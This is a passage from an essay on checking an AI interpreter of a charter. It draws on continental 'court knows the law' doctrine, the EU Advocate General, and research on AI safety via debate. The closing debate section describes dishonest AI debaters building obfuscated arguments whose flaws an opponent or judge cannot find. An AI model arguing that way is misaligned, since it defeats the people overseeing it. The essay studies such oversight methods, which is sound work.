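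American lawyers already have a limited duty of candor about law, which requires them to tell the court about controlling authority directly against their client's position if the opponent hasn't mentioned it. Frankel's draft covered only facts, but a founding-text court could extend this duty by requiring the office to quote disputed passages in full and list every earlier assurance it had given about the clause. Such a rule would be easier to enforce than Frankel's, since anyone can compare a quotation with its source. It would do little to reduce volume and might well increase it.

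### An interpreter that does its own research

An AI interpreter might not need the lawyers' help with any of this. Frankel's intruding judge blundered because he hadn't seen a file, while an AI could read the whole record before the hearing. It could look up the rest of the truncated quotation, find the promise in the footnote and get through the 300 pages. In an AI version of the German procedure, the interpreter might first publish the question it predicts will decide the case, its tentative reading, and the passages for and against that reading. Both sides would then point out what it had missed, and it would search again before ruling. This would go well beyond the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, whose draft award the parties never see.

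The weakness is that the interpreter would direct the search using the same understanding of the text that may be mistaken. By ruling 147 it sees the dispute as being about "background to a financial inquiry", so it looks for rulings about financial background. It finds plenty, and they agree because it wrote them all, each relying on earlier ones. A drafting note about the privacy of letters might be the best evidence of what "only" was meant to exclude, but the interpreter has no reason to think letters are relevant. Even if it reads the note, it may file it under another topic.

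Searching again may not help much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the interpreter misses the best argument for the narrow reading in 20% of disputes. If a second search failed independently of the first, both would miss it in only 4%. But suppose half of the misses happen because the interpreter misunderstands the clause in a way that defeats every search it runs. Two searches would then still miss the argument in about 11% of disputes, and further searches could not bring the figure below 10%. How much of an AI system's error persists from one search to the next is an empirical question.

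Consistency could also hide the problem. Gross thinks German courts are probably more consistent than American ones, and he suggests that when a dispute is about norms, the answer courts usually give may be the best guide to the right one. That is sensible for questions like the proper sentence for theft, where the law leaves a range open. But under a founding text, a departure from the text would count as correct as soon as it became common. If the interpreter returned to the charter's narrow reading in ruling 201, that ruling would be the outlier.

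Gross's point about doctors suggests a partial remedy, making the interpreter try to refute its own reading. It could form a view of each case from only the charter and the drafting notes before reading the earlier rulings. This would reduce the influence of its own precedents, but it wouldn't remove a misunderstanding that came from its training.

Someone who wants the tentative reading to fail would have a reason to examine the search and ask why it covered financial records but not letters. Bohlander describes German lawyers in a similar position. The judge now does so much of the work that the lawyers mostly act as a check on the court.

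## The case for a court that finds the law itself

In much of continental Europe, the judge is responsible for finding the law even when the parties control the rest of the case. The Latin maxim for this is *iura novit curia*, "the court knows the law". In the quarrel over the garden wall, the builder might argue that "completion" means a house fit to live in, and the customer that it means everything on the plans. A judge who follows the maxim could reject both readings and hold that, under the civil code, payment fell due when the customer moved in. *From Iura Novit Curia to Zeno's Paradox of Motion* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2015) describes the situation in general terms, with the claimant arguing A, the defendant arguing B, and the tribunal deciding on C.

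The maxim goes back to medieval commentators on Roman law and often appears with another, da mihi factum, dabo tibi ius ("give me the facts and I will give ..."). The parties have to prove the facts but not the law, so a legal argument is closer to advice than to evidence. A judge can't find that a storm knocked the wall over if nobody offers evidence of a storm, but still has to work out what "completion" means if nobody offers a decent argument about it. Common-law systems generally reject the maxim, as NYU Law's *Iura Novit Curia* explains, and American courts officially follow the contrary principle of party presentation.

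It is less clear how much the maxim requires. *Va Savoir!*, a study of its use in France, examines seven definitions. In practice, a lot depends on whether a judge is allowed or required to look beyond the parties' arguments.

### How far the duty goes

In 2003 a Frenchman bought a used car for €4,250 from a dealer who gave a three-month warranty. The water pump and radiator failed within that time, and he sued to get back part of the price, arguing that the car had a hidden defect. He lost because the repairs didn't prove that the defect was there before the sale. He then told the Cour de cassation (2007), France's highest civil court, that the judges should have considered a better claim, that the dealer had failed to deliver the car he was promised. The court rejected this argument, holding that judges must give the facts their correct legal label but don't usually have to change the legal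 basis of a claim.

According to an official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, a judge must look for a legal basis in the facts if the claimant gives none. Oddly, a claimant who gives the wrong one gets less help. The judge may replace it if the facts are already in the debate and both sides can comment, but doesn't have to.

Other countries have different rules about what judges may raise themselves. Fekete (2014), in *Raising Points of Law on the Courts' Own Motion*, describes a 2005 decision by Belgium's highest court that judges must find the legal rules that apply to the facts the parties rely on. Hungarian judges generally have to stay within the parties' claims, with exceptions such as deciding on their own initiative which divorcing parent a child will live with. The child isn't a party to the divorce, and Fekete thinks the interests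 of the public or of third parties could justify all such exceptions.

The boundary between law and fact was hard to draw in the European Court of Human Rights' *Radomilja and Others v. Croatia* (2018). Several families claimed land near Split that the land register listed as the town's. They relied on adverse possession, the rule that someone who holds land for long enough can become its owner. One group had held its plots since 1912 and needed 40 years of possession, but the Croatian courts refused to count the years from 1941 to 1991.

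An earlier European Court judgment, Trgo v. Croatia, might have helped the families, because it relied on a short-lived Croatian law that did count those years. But the families told the Court that Trgo didn't apply to them, and they left the 50 years out of their complaint. A chamber of seven judges applied Trgo anyway and found a violation of their property rights.

The Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, disagreed. It confirmed that the Court may decide a complaint under an article of the European Convention that the applicants never cited, because it is "master of the characterisation to be given in law to the facts". But it can't add facts that the applicants left out, and it treated the 50 years as a fact. The families now wanted those years included, but the Grand Chamber regarded this as a new complaint and rejected it as too late. It found no violation, by 14 votes to 3.

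Three judges who agreed that there was no violation still objected to the majority's reasoning. The Croatian government had never argued that the families were too late, so the majority had raised the point for it while holding the families strictly to their own words. The three judges worried that the Court's power over legal characterization might look like a "carte blanche". The majority answered that the Court must apply the time limit whether or not a government raises it. Still, any adjudicator that can look beyond the parties' arguments could do so more readily for one side than the other.

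The EU's Court of Justice has had to decide when national courts must apply EU law that no party has raised. *Van Schijndel and van Veen v Stichting Pensioenfonds voor Fysiotherapeuten* (1995) concerned two men who objected to compulsory membership of a Dutch pension fund for physiotherapists. They didn't argue that it broke EU competition rules until they reached the Dutch supreme court. The Court of Justice held that if domestic law allows a national court to apply such rules unasked, the court must do so. But a national court doesn't have to give up its "passive role" by going beyond the dispute the parties defined or relying on facts outside their case. One reason for this limit was that new arguments cause delay.

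In *Peterbroeck, Van Campenhout & Cie SCS v Belgian State* (1995), the Court of Justice found that a Belgian rule barring courts from raising EU law on their own initiative was unjustifiable in the circumstances. In a 2007 case about foot-and-mouth disease, it held that EU law doesn't require a national court to raise a point if the parties had a genuine opportunity to raise it themselves. The maxim that the court knows the law is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a court may still let a party lose for failing to make the right argument.

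### Why the rule suits a public text

The best reason for the rule is that the meaning of a public text shouldn't depend on who happened to litigate, or how well. The families in Radomilja similarly told the Grand Chamber that if a bad legal argument could defeat a good case, only applicants who made the same arguments as the Court would win.

In the records case, suppose the security office keeps two residents' bank records for identical reasons. The first resident's lawyer relies on the word "only". The second resident's lawyer argues that ruling 146 was about a larger bank branch. If the interpreter picks the better of the two arguments in each hearing, the office may have to delete the first resident's records but not the second's, even though the same clause governs both. The second ruling then becomes a precedent for everyone else. An interpreter that had to find the law itself would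 consider the word "only" in both cases.

The parties might also agree on a wrong reading of the law. Fekete reports that French judges have to accept an express agreement between the parties about how to characterize a disputed point. That seems sensible when only the parties' money is at stake, but less so when the rule protects other people. Cordero-Moss (2018), in *General Report on Jura Novit Arbiter*, imagines two companies that divide the EU market between them, choose the law of the Bahamas for their contract and add that "EU law shall not apply". In most of the 15 jurisdictions she surveyed, arbitrators may consider laws that the parties didn't choose, though in Brazil and Switzerland an express exclusion like this would usually stop them.

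The security office and a resident could make a similar bargain, in which the office deletes one file and the resident accepts the broad reading of "relevant".

The rule is also valuable when only one side appears. Cordero-Moss notes that arbitrators evaluate that party's legal arguments independently rather than accepting them automatically. An interpreter could do the same for a resident who never appears.

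### Surprise and the duty to invite comment

The main objection to the rule is that it can take the parties by surprise. They can prepare for each other's arguments, but not for one that first appears in the judgment. Cordero-Moss explains that this can do harm even if the judge knows the law, because parties choose their evidence to fit the legal arguments they expect. If the judge decides the building dispute based on when the customer moved in, the customer may have a receipt from the movers at home that would have changed the result.

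The usual remedy is to require judges to invite comment first. Under Article 16 of the French code of civil procedure, judges can't base a decision on a legal point they raised themselves unless they have invited the parties to comment on it. An earlier provision let judges raise pure points of law regardless of the legal basis the parties had chosen. Fekete reports that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled that provision in 1979 because it threatened the equality of citizens and the adversarial character of trials.

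International arbitration has produced many disputes about rulings that surprised the parties. Most courts can't overturn an award just because the arbitrators got the law wrong, so the loser has to find fault with the procedure. In one case, a Spanish agent had the exclusive right to find a new club for a Brazilian footballer living in Portugal. The player found a club, allegedly without the agent's help, and the agent claimed his fee anyway. Before the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the two sides argued about whether Swiss law required an exclusive agent to have contributed to the move. The panel decided that the agent had done nothing to earn the fee. It then added that a Swiss statute, which neither side had mentioned, made the exclusivity clause void.

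The statute didn't apply because, according to Laurent Lévy's *Jura Novit Curia* (Wolters Kluwer), it covered only agents who lived in Switzerland. In 2009 the Swiss Federal Tribunal, the country's highest court, annulled the award because the panel should have warned the parties that it meant to rely on the statute. With that warning, the agent's lawyer could have corrected the mistake in one sentence.

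Such annulments are rare. Lévy believed this was the first time the Swiss court had annulled an award in spite of iura novit curia. Wolters Kluwer's *Iura novit curia* reports that, four months later, the court decided that parties have no general right to comment on how arbitrators legally characterize the facts. They may comment only on legal grounds that they neither raised nor could reasonably have anticipated.

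French courts are stricter. In Engel Austria v Don Trade, a court of appeal annulled an award because the arbitrators had applied principles of Austrian law that the parties hadn't debated. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrators Applying the Law* (2022) contrasts this with a Frankfurt court's decision to enforce an award based on an argument neither party had raised. Ten of the 15 jurisdictions in Cordero-Moss's survey require arbitrators to invite comment on their own legal reasoning. Brazil and Germany don't, and Austria, Singapore and Switzerland require it only to a limited extent.

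### An interpreter presumed to know its charter

When a human court claims to know the law, other people can check the claim. Higher courts can reverse its rulings, and anyone can look up whether a Swiss statute applies to an agent in Spain. An AI interpreter might know every line of its charter and the drafting notes, but that knowledge doesn't settle what "relevant" means, and nobody has the authority to correct its final rulings.

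An advocate could then only prompt the interpreter. If the advocate overlooks the narrow reading, the interpreter's confident but wrong reading goes uncorrected. If the advocate argues for the narrow reading, the interpreter may answer that it has already considered and rejected it. Because this answer will often be correct, mistaken rejections will be harder to spot.

A duty to announce the intended reading and hear objections, as in the AI version of the German procedure, would restore some of the contest. But the duties that courts recognize today would do little in the records case. The Swiss exception covers only grounds that the parties couldn't have anticipated, and the reading of the records clause changed so slowly that anyone who had read ruling 146 could have anticipated ruling 147. The French duty applies only to points that judges raise themselves, and here the security office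 would probably propose each extension.

The interpreter would therefore have to state how it reads the charter's words in every case, even those that look routine. For example, it might say that "relevant" covers any record that might help some inquiry. A lawyer who had planned to argue about ruling 146 would then know what to challenge.

Somebody also has to respond to the announcement. In a comment on Lévy's article, Lisa Spagnolo points out that parties in Australian courts have refused a judge's invitation to argue about the applicable law. A resident who doesn't know about the file can't respond, so the interpreter shouldn't treat silence as agreement. It could invite objections from anyone, or send its reading to an independent official like the EU's Advocate General.

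Even then, the benefit would depend on how the interpreter handled objections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its initial reading is wrong in 10 disputes out of 100, and that someone objects in half of all disputes. If the interpreter accepts 60% of the sound objections, it corrects 3 of its 10 errors. But if it also accepts 5% of the unsound objections, it makes about 2 new errors, leaving a little over 9. If someone objected in every dispute, the total would fall to about 8.5. If the interpreter accepted no unsound objections, the total would fall to 7, even with objections in only half of disputes.

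## The case for an independent public advocate

If an interpreter announces a reading and no resident responds, a permanent official could respond instead. The Advocates General at the EU's Court of Justice do a similar job. They have no client, and they study a case, listen to both sides, and publish an Opinion on how the judges should decide it.

A European Parliament briefing traces the EU court's Advocate General to the French government commissioner, who advised the Conseil d'État before it decided a case. The French delegation pushed for a similar office at the EU court because it fiercely opposed letting judges publish dissents. With an Advocate General, the public would at least see one individual view of the case.

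### How the office works

Article 252 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires an Advocate General to act "with complete impartiality and independence" and to make reasoned submissions in open court. The member states appoint the eleven Advocates General by common accord for renewable six-year terms. Five of the larger states always have one, and the others take turns filling the remaining six posts. Before each appointment, a panel of experts examines the candidate's independence, impartiality and professional conduct, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Independence, Impartiality and the Prevention of Conflicts of Interest*.

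Many cases start when a national court asks what an EU rule means. The parties, the EU institutions and any interested governments send written observations. One of the judges writes a preliminary report, and an Advocate General advises on procedure. If there is a hearing, the Advocate General can question the lawyers. The Advocate General's Opinion follows some weeks or months later and does not bind the judges, who then deliberate in secret without its author.

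Most cases get no Opinion, because the Court may do without one if a case raises no new point of law. Gaudissart, the Court's deputy registrar, reports in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* that 31% of the cases closed in 2025 had an Opinion, down from 39% in 2024. He attributes the fall mainly to a lack of genuinely new points of law.

This is a sensible way for a busy court to save time, but it would work badly in the records case, where each ruling looks much like the last. A court with this rule might ask for an Opinion on the first ruling, and perhaps the hundredth, and decide the rest without one.

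### An argument that the farmers had conceded

In 1998 the EU changed its olive oil market rules, and a Spanish farmers' association, Unión de Pequeños Agricultores, asked the EU courts to annul the regulation. Under the treaty, private parties could challenge such a measure only if it was of "direct and individual concern" to them. Since 1963 the Court of Justice had read "individual" to mean that the measure must affect applicants in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. Under that reading, a regulation that hurt every olive grower in Spain was not of individual concern to any of them, so none could challenge it.

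The association conceded this point but asked for an exception. It argued that the regulation left nothing for the Spanish authorities to implement, so the farmers had nothing to challenge in a Spanish court. At the hearing in November 2001, neither side argued that the Court had misread the word "individual".

Advocate General Jacobs (2002) made that argument four months later in *Unión de Pequeños Agricultores v Council of the European Union*. He rejected the association's exception, which would have made EU judges work out what national law allowed in each case. He proposed instead that a measure should concern people individually whenever it was liable to have a substantial adverse effect on their interests. Albors-Llorens (2003) calls the Opinion "compelling". Jacobs returned to the treaty and asked whether almost forty years of precedent rested on a correct reading of it. The residents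 need someone to question precedent in the same way at ruling 147.

The Court of Justice rejected Jacobs's reading that July. It held that the treaty itself required individual concern, and that only the member states could change this, by amending the treaty. Jacobs thought the case law had added this restriction, while the judges thought it was already in the text and he wanted to remove it. The Opinion didn't settle which reading departed from the treaty, but it made the judges explain publicly why they kept theirs. The association's own argument might not have done that.

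In May 2002, before the judgment, the lower EU court applied part of the reasoning from Jacobs's Opinion to another case, as reported in Agence Europe's *Ruling in Jégo-Quéré case, Court of First Instance places Court of Justice* (2002). The Court of Justice overturned that decision in 2004. The Treaty of Lisbon later gave private parties another route to court, which eased some of the concerns about access. But according to *Epilogue*, an essay on recent reforms of the EU courts, the Court has kept the essentials of its old test despite repeated invitations from scholars and several Advocates General to soften it.

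In April 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta tried a different approach in an Opinion on whether four associations of judges could challenge the Council's approval of Poland's recovery plan. As Eurojus' *The key is in the door* explains, the associations argued that the state of Poland's courts justified a broader reading of the treaty. Ćapeta rejected that argument, partly because of the olive oil judgment. But she proposed a separate test for associations that exist to defend a collective interest, such as judicial independence, under which the judges' associations could sue. The Advocates General were still working on this question after 24 years, when a private client would probably have given up long before.

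### Do the judges follow the Opinion, or just agree with it?

The Court usually reaches the result that its Advocate General recommended. The EU-law scholar Takis Tridimas looked at six months of cases from 1996 and found that the Court followed the Opinion in 88% of them. But the judges deliberate in secret and seldom say whether an Opinion changed their minds, so we can't tell from this figure how many cases they would have decided the same way without one.

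Arrebola, Mauricio and Jiménez Portilla (2016), in *An Econometric Analysis of the Influence of the Advocate General*, tried to measure that influence using 285 cases from 1994 to 2014 in which someone had asked the Court to annul an EU act. They estimated how much more likely the Court was to annul the act when the Advocate General recommended it. Their model controlled for who brought the case, which Advocate General wrote the Opinion, how many judges sat, the subject, and the type of act.

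They found that the Court was "67 per cent more likely" to annul, but the figure is a difference of 67 percentage points. For example, the probability might rise from 10% to 77%, which would be consistent with a sample in which the Court annulled about 35% of the acts. The full model predicted 81% of the outcomes correctly, while always guessing "no annulment" would have been right about 65% of the time.

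The estimate hardly changed as the researchers added variables, which they took as a sign that they hadn't left out anything important. That isn't very reassuring, because none of the variables measures how strong the argument for annulment was. The closest is the number of judges, since the Court tends to assign more judges to harder cases. If the Advocate General and the judges can both recognize an unlawful regulation, the model will show a large effect even if the judges never read the Opinion.

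In an earlier study, Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla found a similar effect, of 60 percentage points on the chance of a ruling for the plaintiff. But they included the Opinion to control for the quality of the legal argument, whereas the later researchers treated the effect as evidence of the Opinion's influence.

Sanchez-Graells (2016) objected that the study had combined cases the Court dismissed after a full analysis with cases it found inadmissible, which are often simpler. He also suggested using annulment cases without an Opinion as a control group. In *Creating reliable econometric models of the CJEU case law*, Arrebola and colleagues replied that cases without an Opinion are the easy ones, so comparing the two groups would be like testing radiotherapy by comparing cancer patients with people who have colds. They are right, but their own method has a milder version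 of the same problem.

*Political Influence and Judicial Authority in the EU*, a newer study by Vallbé and Moreno Castro, uses far more data, covering 5,333 questions from national courts and 41,712 written observations. When the Advocate General agreed with at least one member state, the Court very rarely took a different position. When they disagreed, the Court tended to side with the Advocate General. Vallbé and Moreno Castro suggest that expertise may outweigh pressure from governments, which would be encouraging for a public advocate facing a powerful security office. However, an impartial lawyer's opinions should match an impartial court's rulings more often than those of a government defending its own interests, even if the lawyer persuades no one.

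Arrebola and colleagues describe an experiment that would show whether an Advocate General persuades judges or merely agrees with them. The same Advocate General would write two opposite Opinions on one case, and two panels of judges would each read one before deciding it. They rightly call this unfeasible, because it would mean deceiving the judges. It would be fairly easy with an AI interpreter, because the people running the court could give fresh copies of it the same dispute with an Opinion for the narrow reading, an Opinion for the broad one, or no Opinion. The office would be a waste of money if the ruling never changed, and the public advocate would in effect be the judge if the ruling always followed the Opinion.

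### Advocates drawn from the judges' own ranks

Until October 2024, only the Court of Justice answered national courts' questions about EU law. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, now answers some of them in six fields, including VAT, customs and passengers' rights. By the time of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Court of Justice had sorted almost 100 such questions and sent about nine in ten to the General Court.

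The reform also gave the General Court its own Advocates General. Ćapeta's *The Advocates General at the General Court* (2025) explains that the court's judges elect them from among themselves for three years, renewable once. They advise on cases assigned to chambers other than their own and still sit as judges in other types of cases. The judges elected Maja Brkan and José Martín y Pérez de Nanclares in September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Election of the Judges called upon to perform the duties of an Advocate General* (2025).

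It isn't obvious that the General Court needed Advocates General. Lawmakers chose the six fields partly because the Court of Justice had already decided so many cases there, which suggests that few new points of law remain. Ćapeta counters that the Court of Justice decided 40 VAT and excise cases with an Opinion in 2023 and 2024, and she estimates from their keywords that 33 would now go to the General Court. The General Court first answered a national court's question in *Gotek*, without a hearing or an Opinion, but *Epilogue* describes that question as simple.

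Ćapeta is more worried about cases that turn out to involve a question of principle. An Advocate General at the General Court can't propose an answer to such a question, and must advise sending the case back to the Court of Justice. She thinks this may give Advocates General an incentive not to look for these questions. In the records case, a public advocate with the same limit could write about how ruling 146 applies to a new bank branch, but would have to hand over any serious doubt about what "relevant" means.

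The elections would also be a poor model for an AI interpreter. An Advocate General who hopes for a second term needs the votes of colleagues whose reasoning they may have criticized. The nearest AI equivalent would be a second copy of the interpreter, instructed to write Opinions. It wouldn't need anyone's vote, but it would probably share the interpreter's misunderstandings of the charter.

### The last word

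An Opinion comes after the parties have finished speaking, so a party hurt by a mistake in it may have no chance to correct it. The main objection is that a court shouldn't rely on an argument the parties never got to challenge. This isn't strictly a problem of equality of arms, the requirement that each side have a fair chance to present its case against the other, because neither side can answer the Opinion.

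The European Court of Human Rights accepted this objection in Vermeulen v. Belgium (1996). Vermeulen had appealed to Belgium's Court of Cassation after a lower court declared him bankrupt. A state law officer gave an opinion at the end of the hearing, when Vermeulen could no longer reply, and then joined the judges' deliberations as an adviser. The European Court held that parties must in principle be able to comment on anything meant to influence the court's decision, even if it comes from an independent official. Belgium changed its law in 2000 to let parties respond and to keep the officer out of the deliberations.

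Emesa Sugar, a company that shipped sugar from Aruba to the EU, asked the Court of Justice for permission to respond to an Advocate General's Opinion. The Court refused in February 2000. It said that an Advocate General is a member of the Court with the same status as a judge and answers to no outside authority, so an Opinion is part of how the Court reaches its own decision. It added that replies would cause delay, partly because they would need to be translated. The Court noted that it could reopen the hearing if it lacked information or if the case might depend on an argument that the parties hadn't debated.

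The first reason has some merit, since parties don't normally get to answer a judge's draft either. But it doesn't help a party who loses because of a mistake in the Opinion. Delay is also a weaker excuse for an AI interpreter, which could read a two-page reply in seconds.

In Kress v. France (2001), the European Court of Human Rights examined the role of France's government commissioner, the model for the EU office. Marlène Kress had sued a hospital over serious complications from an operation. The Court found no violation in the commissioner speaking last, because lawyers could ask in advance which way the commissioner would argue and could send the judges a short note afterwards. But it found that the commissioner's presence at the deliberations was a violation, because someone who had just argued publicly for one result might appear to get another chance to argue for it in private.

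France first let the commissioner attend deliberations in silence, but the European Court rejected this too in 2006. Since then, commissioners have stayed out of deliberations in France's lower administrative courts, and parties before the Conseil d'État can ask for the same. A 2009 reform renamed the office "public rapporteur" and let lawyers make brief oral comments after the rapporteur speaks.

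The Court of Justice hasn't gone as far. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the Court of Justice's procedure in 2009, in a case about Dutch cockle fishing, largely because that court can reopen a hearing. But a party can't demand a reopening simply because it disagrees with the Opinion, according to a 2018 judgment excerpted in *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025), a paper on legal search tools.

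### How an Advocate General differs from an opponent

An Advocate General recommends the reading they think is right, whereas an opposing lawyer attacks the other side's reading whether or not they believe it is wrong. This makes an Advocate General's arguments easier to trust, and an interpreter might reasonably take an unexpected argument more seriously when the person making it has nothing to gain. The parties also can't settle with an Advocate General or persuade one to drop an awkward point, and Jacobs could argue a point that the side he agreed with had conceded.

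The disadvantage appears when the Advocate General agrees with the court. Suppose the public advocate in the records case reads all 146 earlier rulings and sincerely concludes that "relevant" has a broad meaning. The Opinion will then support the office. If the resident has no lawyer, nobody will have argued for the narrow reading, and the ruling will look better tested than it was.

Shared mistakes are a risk at a court where everyone has similar training. Advocates General and judges are mostly senior lawyers and academics who know the same case law and work in the same building for years. High agreement between them could mean that the law is usually clear, or that they tend to make the same mistakes.

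Unlike the lone investigator in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, an Advocate General gets the same pay whatever the decision, and so has no financial reason to stop searching early. But there is also no reward for continuing. The main motive to keep searching must be professional pride, which is strengthened because an Advocate General signs the Opinion, while the Court issues its judgments collectively.

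### A public advocate before an AI interpreter

The office would need some changes before it could catch departures by an AI interpreter.

Neither the security office nor the company that built the interpreter should choose the public advocate. A single long term would be safer than a renewable one, because the EU's Advocates General publish their views under their own names, where the governments that reappoint them can read them. The term also has to be secure in practice. Eleanor Sharpston, the British Advocate General, lost her post after Brexit, before her six years were up. Kochenov and Butler argue that Brexit was only a pretext, and that the member states had no power to remove her.

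The public advocate should have access to every ruling. The interpreter shouldn't decide which cases deserve an Opinion, because it classified ruling 147 as routine. The US surveillance court similarly controls which cases its appointed amici see. But the public advocate couldn't write an Opinion on every ruling. The Court of Justice closed 239 cases with an Opinion in 2025, or about 22 for each Advocate General. If an AI interpreter issued 10,000 rulings a year, eleven human advocates working at that pace would cover about 2% of them.

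A public advocate would have to sample, perhaps by comparing every twenty-fifth ruling on the records clause with the charter before reading any of the precedents. That would mean only eight Opinions over 200 rulings, including one on the hundredth ruling, around which the test loosened most. The advocate would also need the power to ask for an old ruling to be reopened. Otherwise, the interpreter could agree that ruling 100 was wrong and continue to rely on ruling 99.

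The advocate should publish each Opinion before the interpreter rules, including Opinions that support the interpreter. Each one should also contain the best argument against the current reading, even if the advocate rejects it. This would provide some of the benefit of having an opponent, though people tend to argue less well for views they don't hold. The interpreter should then have to answer the Opinion point by point. The Court of Justice has no such duty, and Arrebola and colleagues note that the Court rarely mentions in its judgments whether it followed the Opinion.

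Both sides should be able to answer the Opinion in writing before the ruling, and the advocate should have no private contact with the interpreter. If the interpreter is an AI system, the advocate shouldn't give it any notes, instructions or training data that the parties can't see.

Secrecy makes this last condition hard to meet. The security office may refuse to let a resident read a file about an open inquiry, so the resident can't answer what the advocate has written about it. But the office has much less reason to hide how it interprets the word "relevant". The advocate could put the facts in a sealed annex and publish the argument about the charter, so residents could at least respond to the argument.

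## The case for AI advocates before AI judges

Human advocates could write Opinions on only a small sample of an AI interpreter's rulings, but AI advocates could argue about every one. The theory behind this began with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed that two AI systems argue before a less capable human judge.

People often train AI systems by rating their answers, but this stops working once the answers are too hard for people to rate. Irving and colleagues tried to solve this problem with AI debate, in which two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The researchers hoped that honesty would be the best strategy, because they thought it was "harder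 to lie than to refute a lie".

Their debaters differ from lawyers in that each chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. The debates are also mainly for training, and a trained system could answer the question without a debate. A court with AI advocates would hold a debate in every case and probably assign the sides, so one advocate would often be defending the worse reading.

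### From a large claim to a small one

Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. One AI system suggests Alaska and another suggests Bali. The first points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, which the judge can check.

Counting prime numbers shows how far this narrowing can go. Suppose a judge can tell whether one small number is prime but has no time to check a whole list. Alice, an AI debater, claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. Her opponent Bob objects, so she has to say how many are in each half. She says four from 1 to 8, which is true, so she has to say three from 9 to 16 to reach seven. Bob challenges the second half. Alice now says one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second group. She says that one of 13 and 14 is prime, and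 one of 15 and 16. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Alice could choose where to put the extra prime, but she couldn't leave it out, because the parts must add up to the total. Each challenge halves the range, so a list of a trillion numbers would take about 40 challenges, and the judge would still have to test only one number.

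### How much a weak judge can settle

Computer scientists call a procedure "polynomial-time" if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square. They use this as a rough test of whether a procedure is fast enough to be practical. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer questions in a class called P. If an AI system supplies a solution, the judge can also answer questions in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, as with a large sudoku.

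A judge can settle harder questions when a second system can reply, and harder ones still with each further round. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play and a polynomial number of rounds, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists think this class is much larger than P. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell who is winning halfway through a game, because that depends on an enormous tree of possible moves. But if two perfect players finish the game, the novice only has to count the score.

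The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never miss the best move, and a judge who never gets the last small step wrong. It also assumes that the debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody shows the coin. In the records case, AI advocates could therefore debate the public charter more reliably than the security office's secret files.

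Irving and colleagues call the PSPACE result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough. They worry that judges may believe whatever they want to believe, and that a much stronger debater could tell lies its opponent can't refute. They also admit that training AI systems to be convincing sounds dangerous.

If debate works, checking it could require very little reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits, 20 to locate the step and 3 to check it. By analogy, a human reviewer might check one disputed point in every ruling instead of studying a small sample of rulings in full.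 But this works only if the second debater can find the wrong step.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could keep an opponent from finding the flaw in an argument. The debater builds a long argument from plausible steps. Both sides may know that the conclusion is false, but neither can tell which step is wrong. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem, and it came up when people debated each other.

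*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors can be impractically slow. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of them does, but he has to guess which. Alice then splits the range he picks into ten, and so on. After six rounds, Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of having guessed right every time.

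The judge can't take Bob's word that an argument has a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about a sound argument too. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives one earlier solution that works for debaters with limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that it requires debaters to write out the whole argument, so they can no longer debate a small part of an argument that is too long to write out.

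In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a part she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains from his error only if she gets its direction right. They repeat the process with the part she picked, until a human judges the last one.

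With the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one contains a factor and that each has a 90% chance of being empty. Whichever range Alice picks is probably empty, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range the same way, he will be off by about one point in the next round. Alice gains almost nothing because she can't find the flaw either.

This solution comes with conditions:

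- **Bob needs more computing power than Alice.** How much more depends on the number of parts. One factor in the formula is 4,096 for four parts but about a billion for ten, so Alice has to keep each list short.
- **Alice has to know whether each part is true.** Otherwise she can't reliably pick out Bob's errors, and may lose even when her claim is correct.
- **Alice's argument has to be "stable".** Small errors in the parts must cause only small errors in the conclusion. If she can't find a stable argument for a true claim, she will tend to lose.

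Even then, the guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each one. An early version of the proof had an error in the definition of stability, which three of the coauthors found and fixed.

### Why long chains of precedent are fragile

Stability is the most important condition for a court. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 30 studies soundly support it, and Alice claims that 20 do. If the drug is not effective, at least 5 of those 20 studies must be unsound, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she claims only 16, a single unsound study could change the answer, and Bob's chance might be as low as one in 16.

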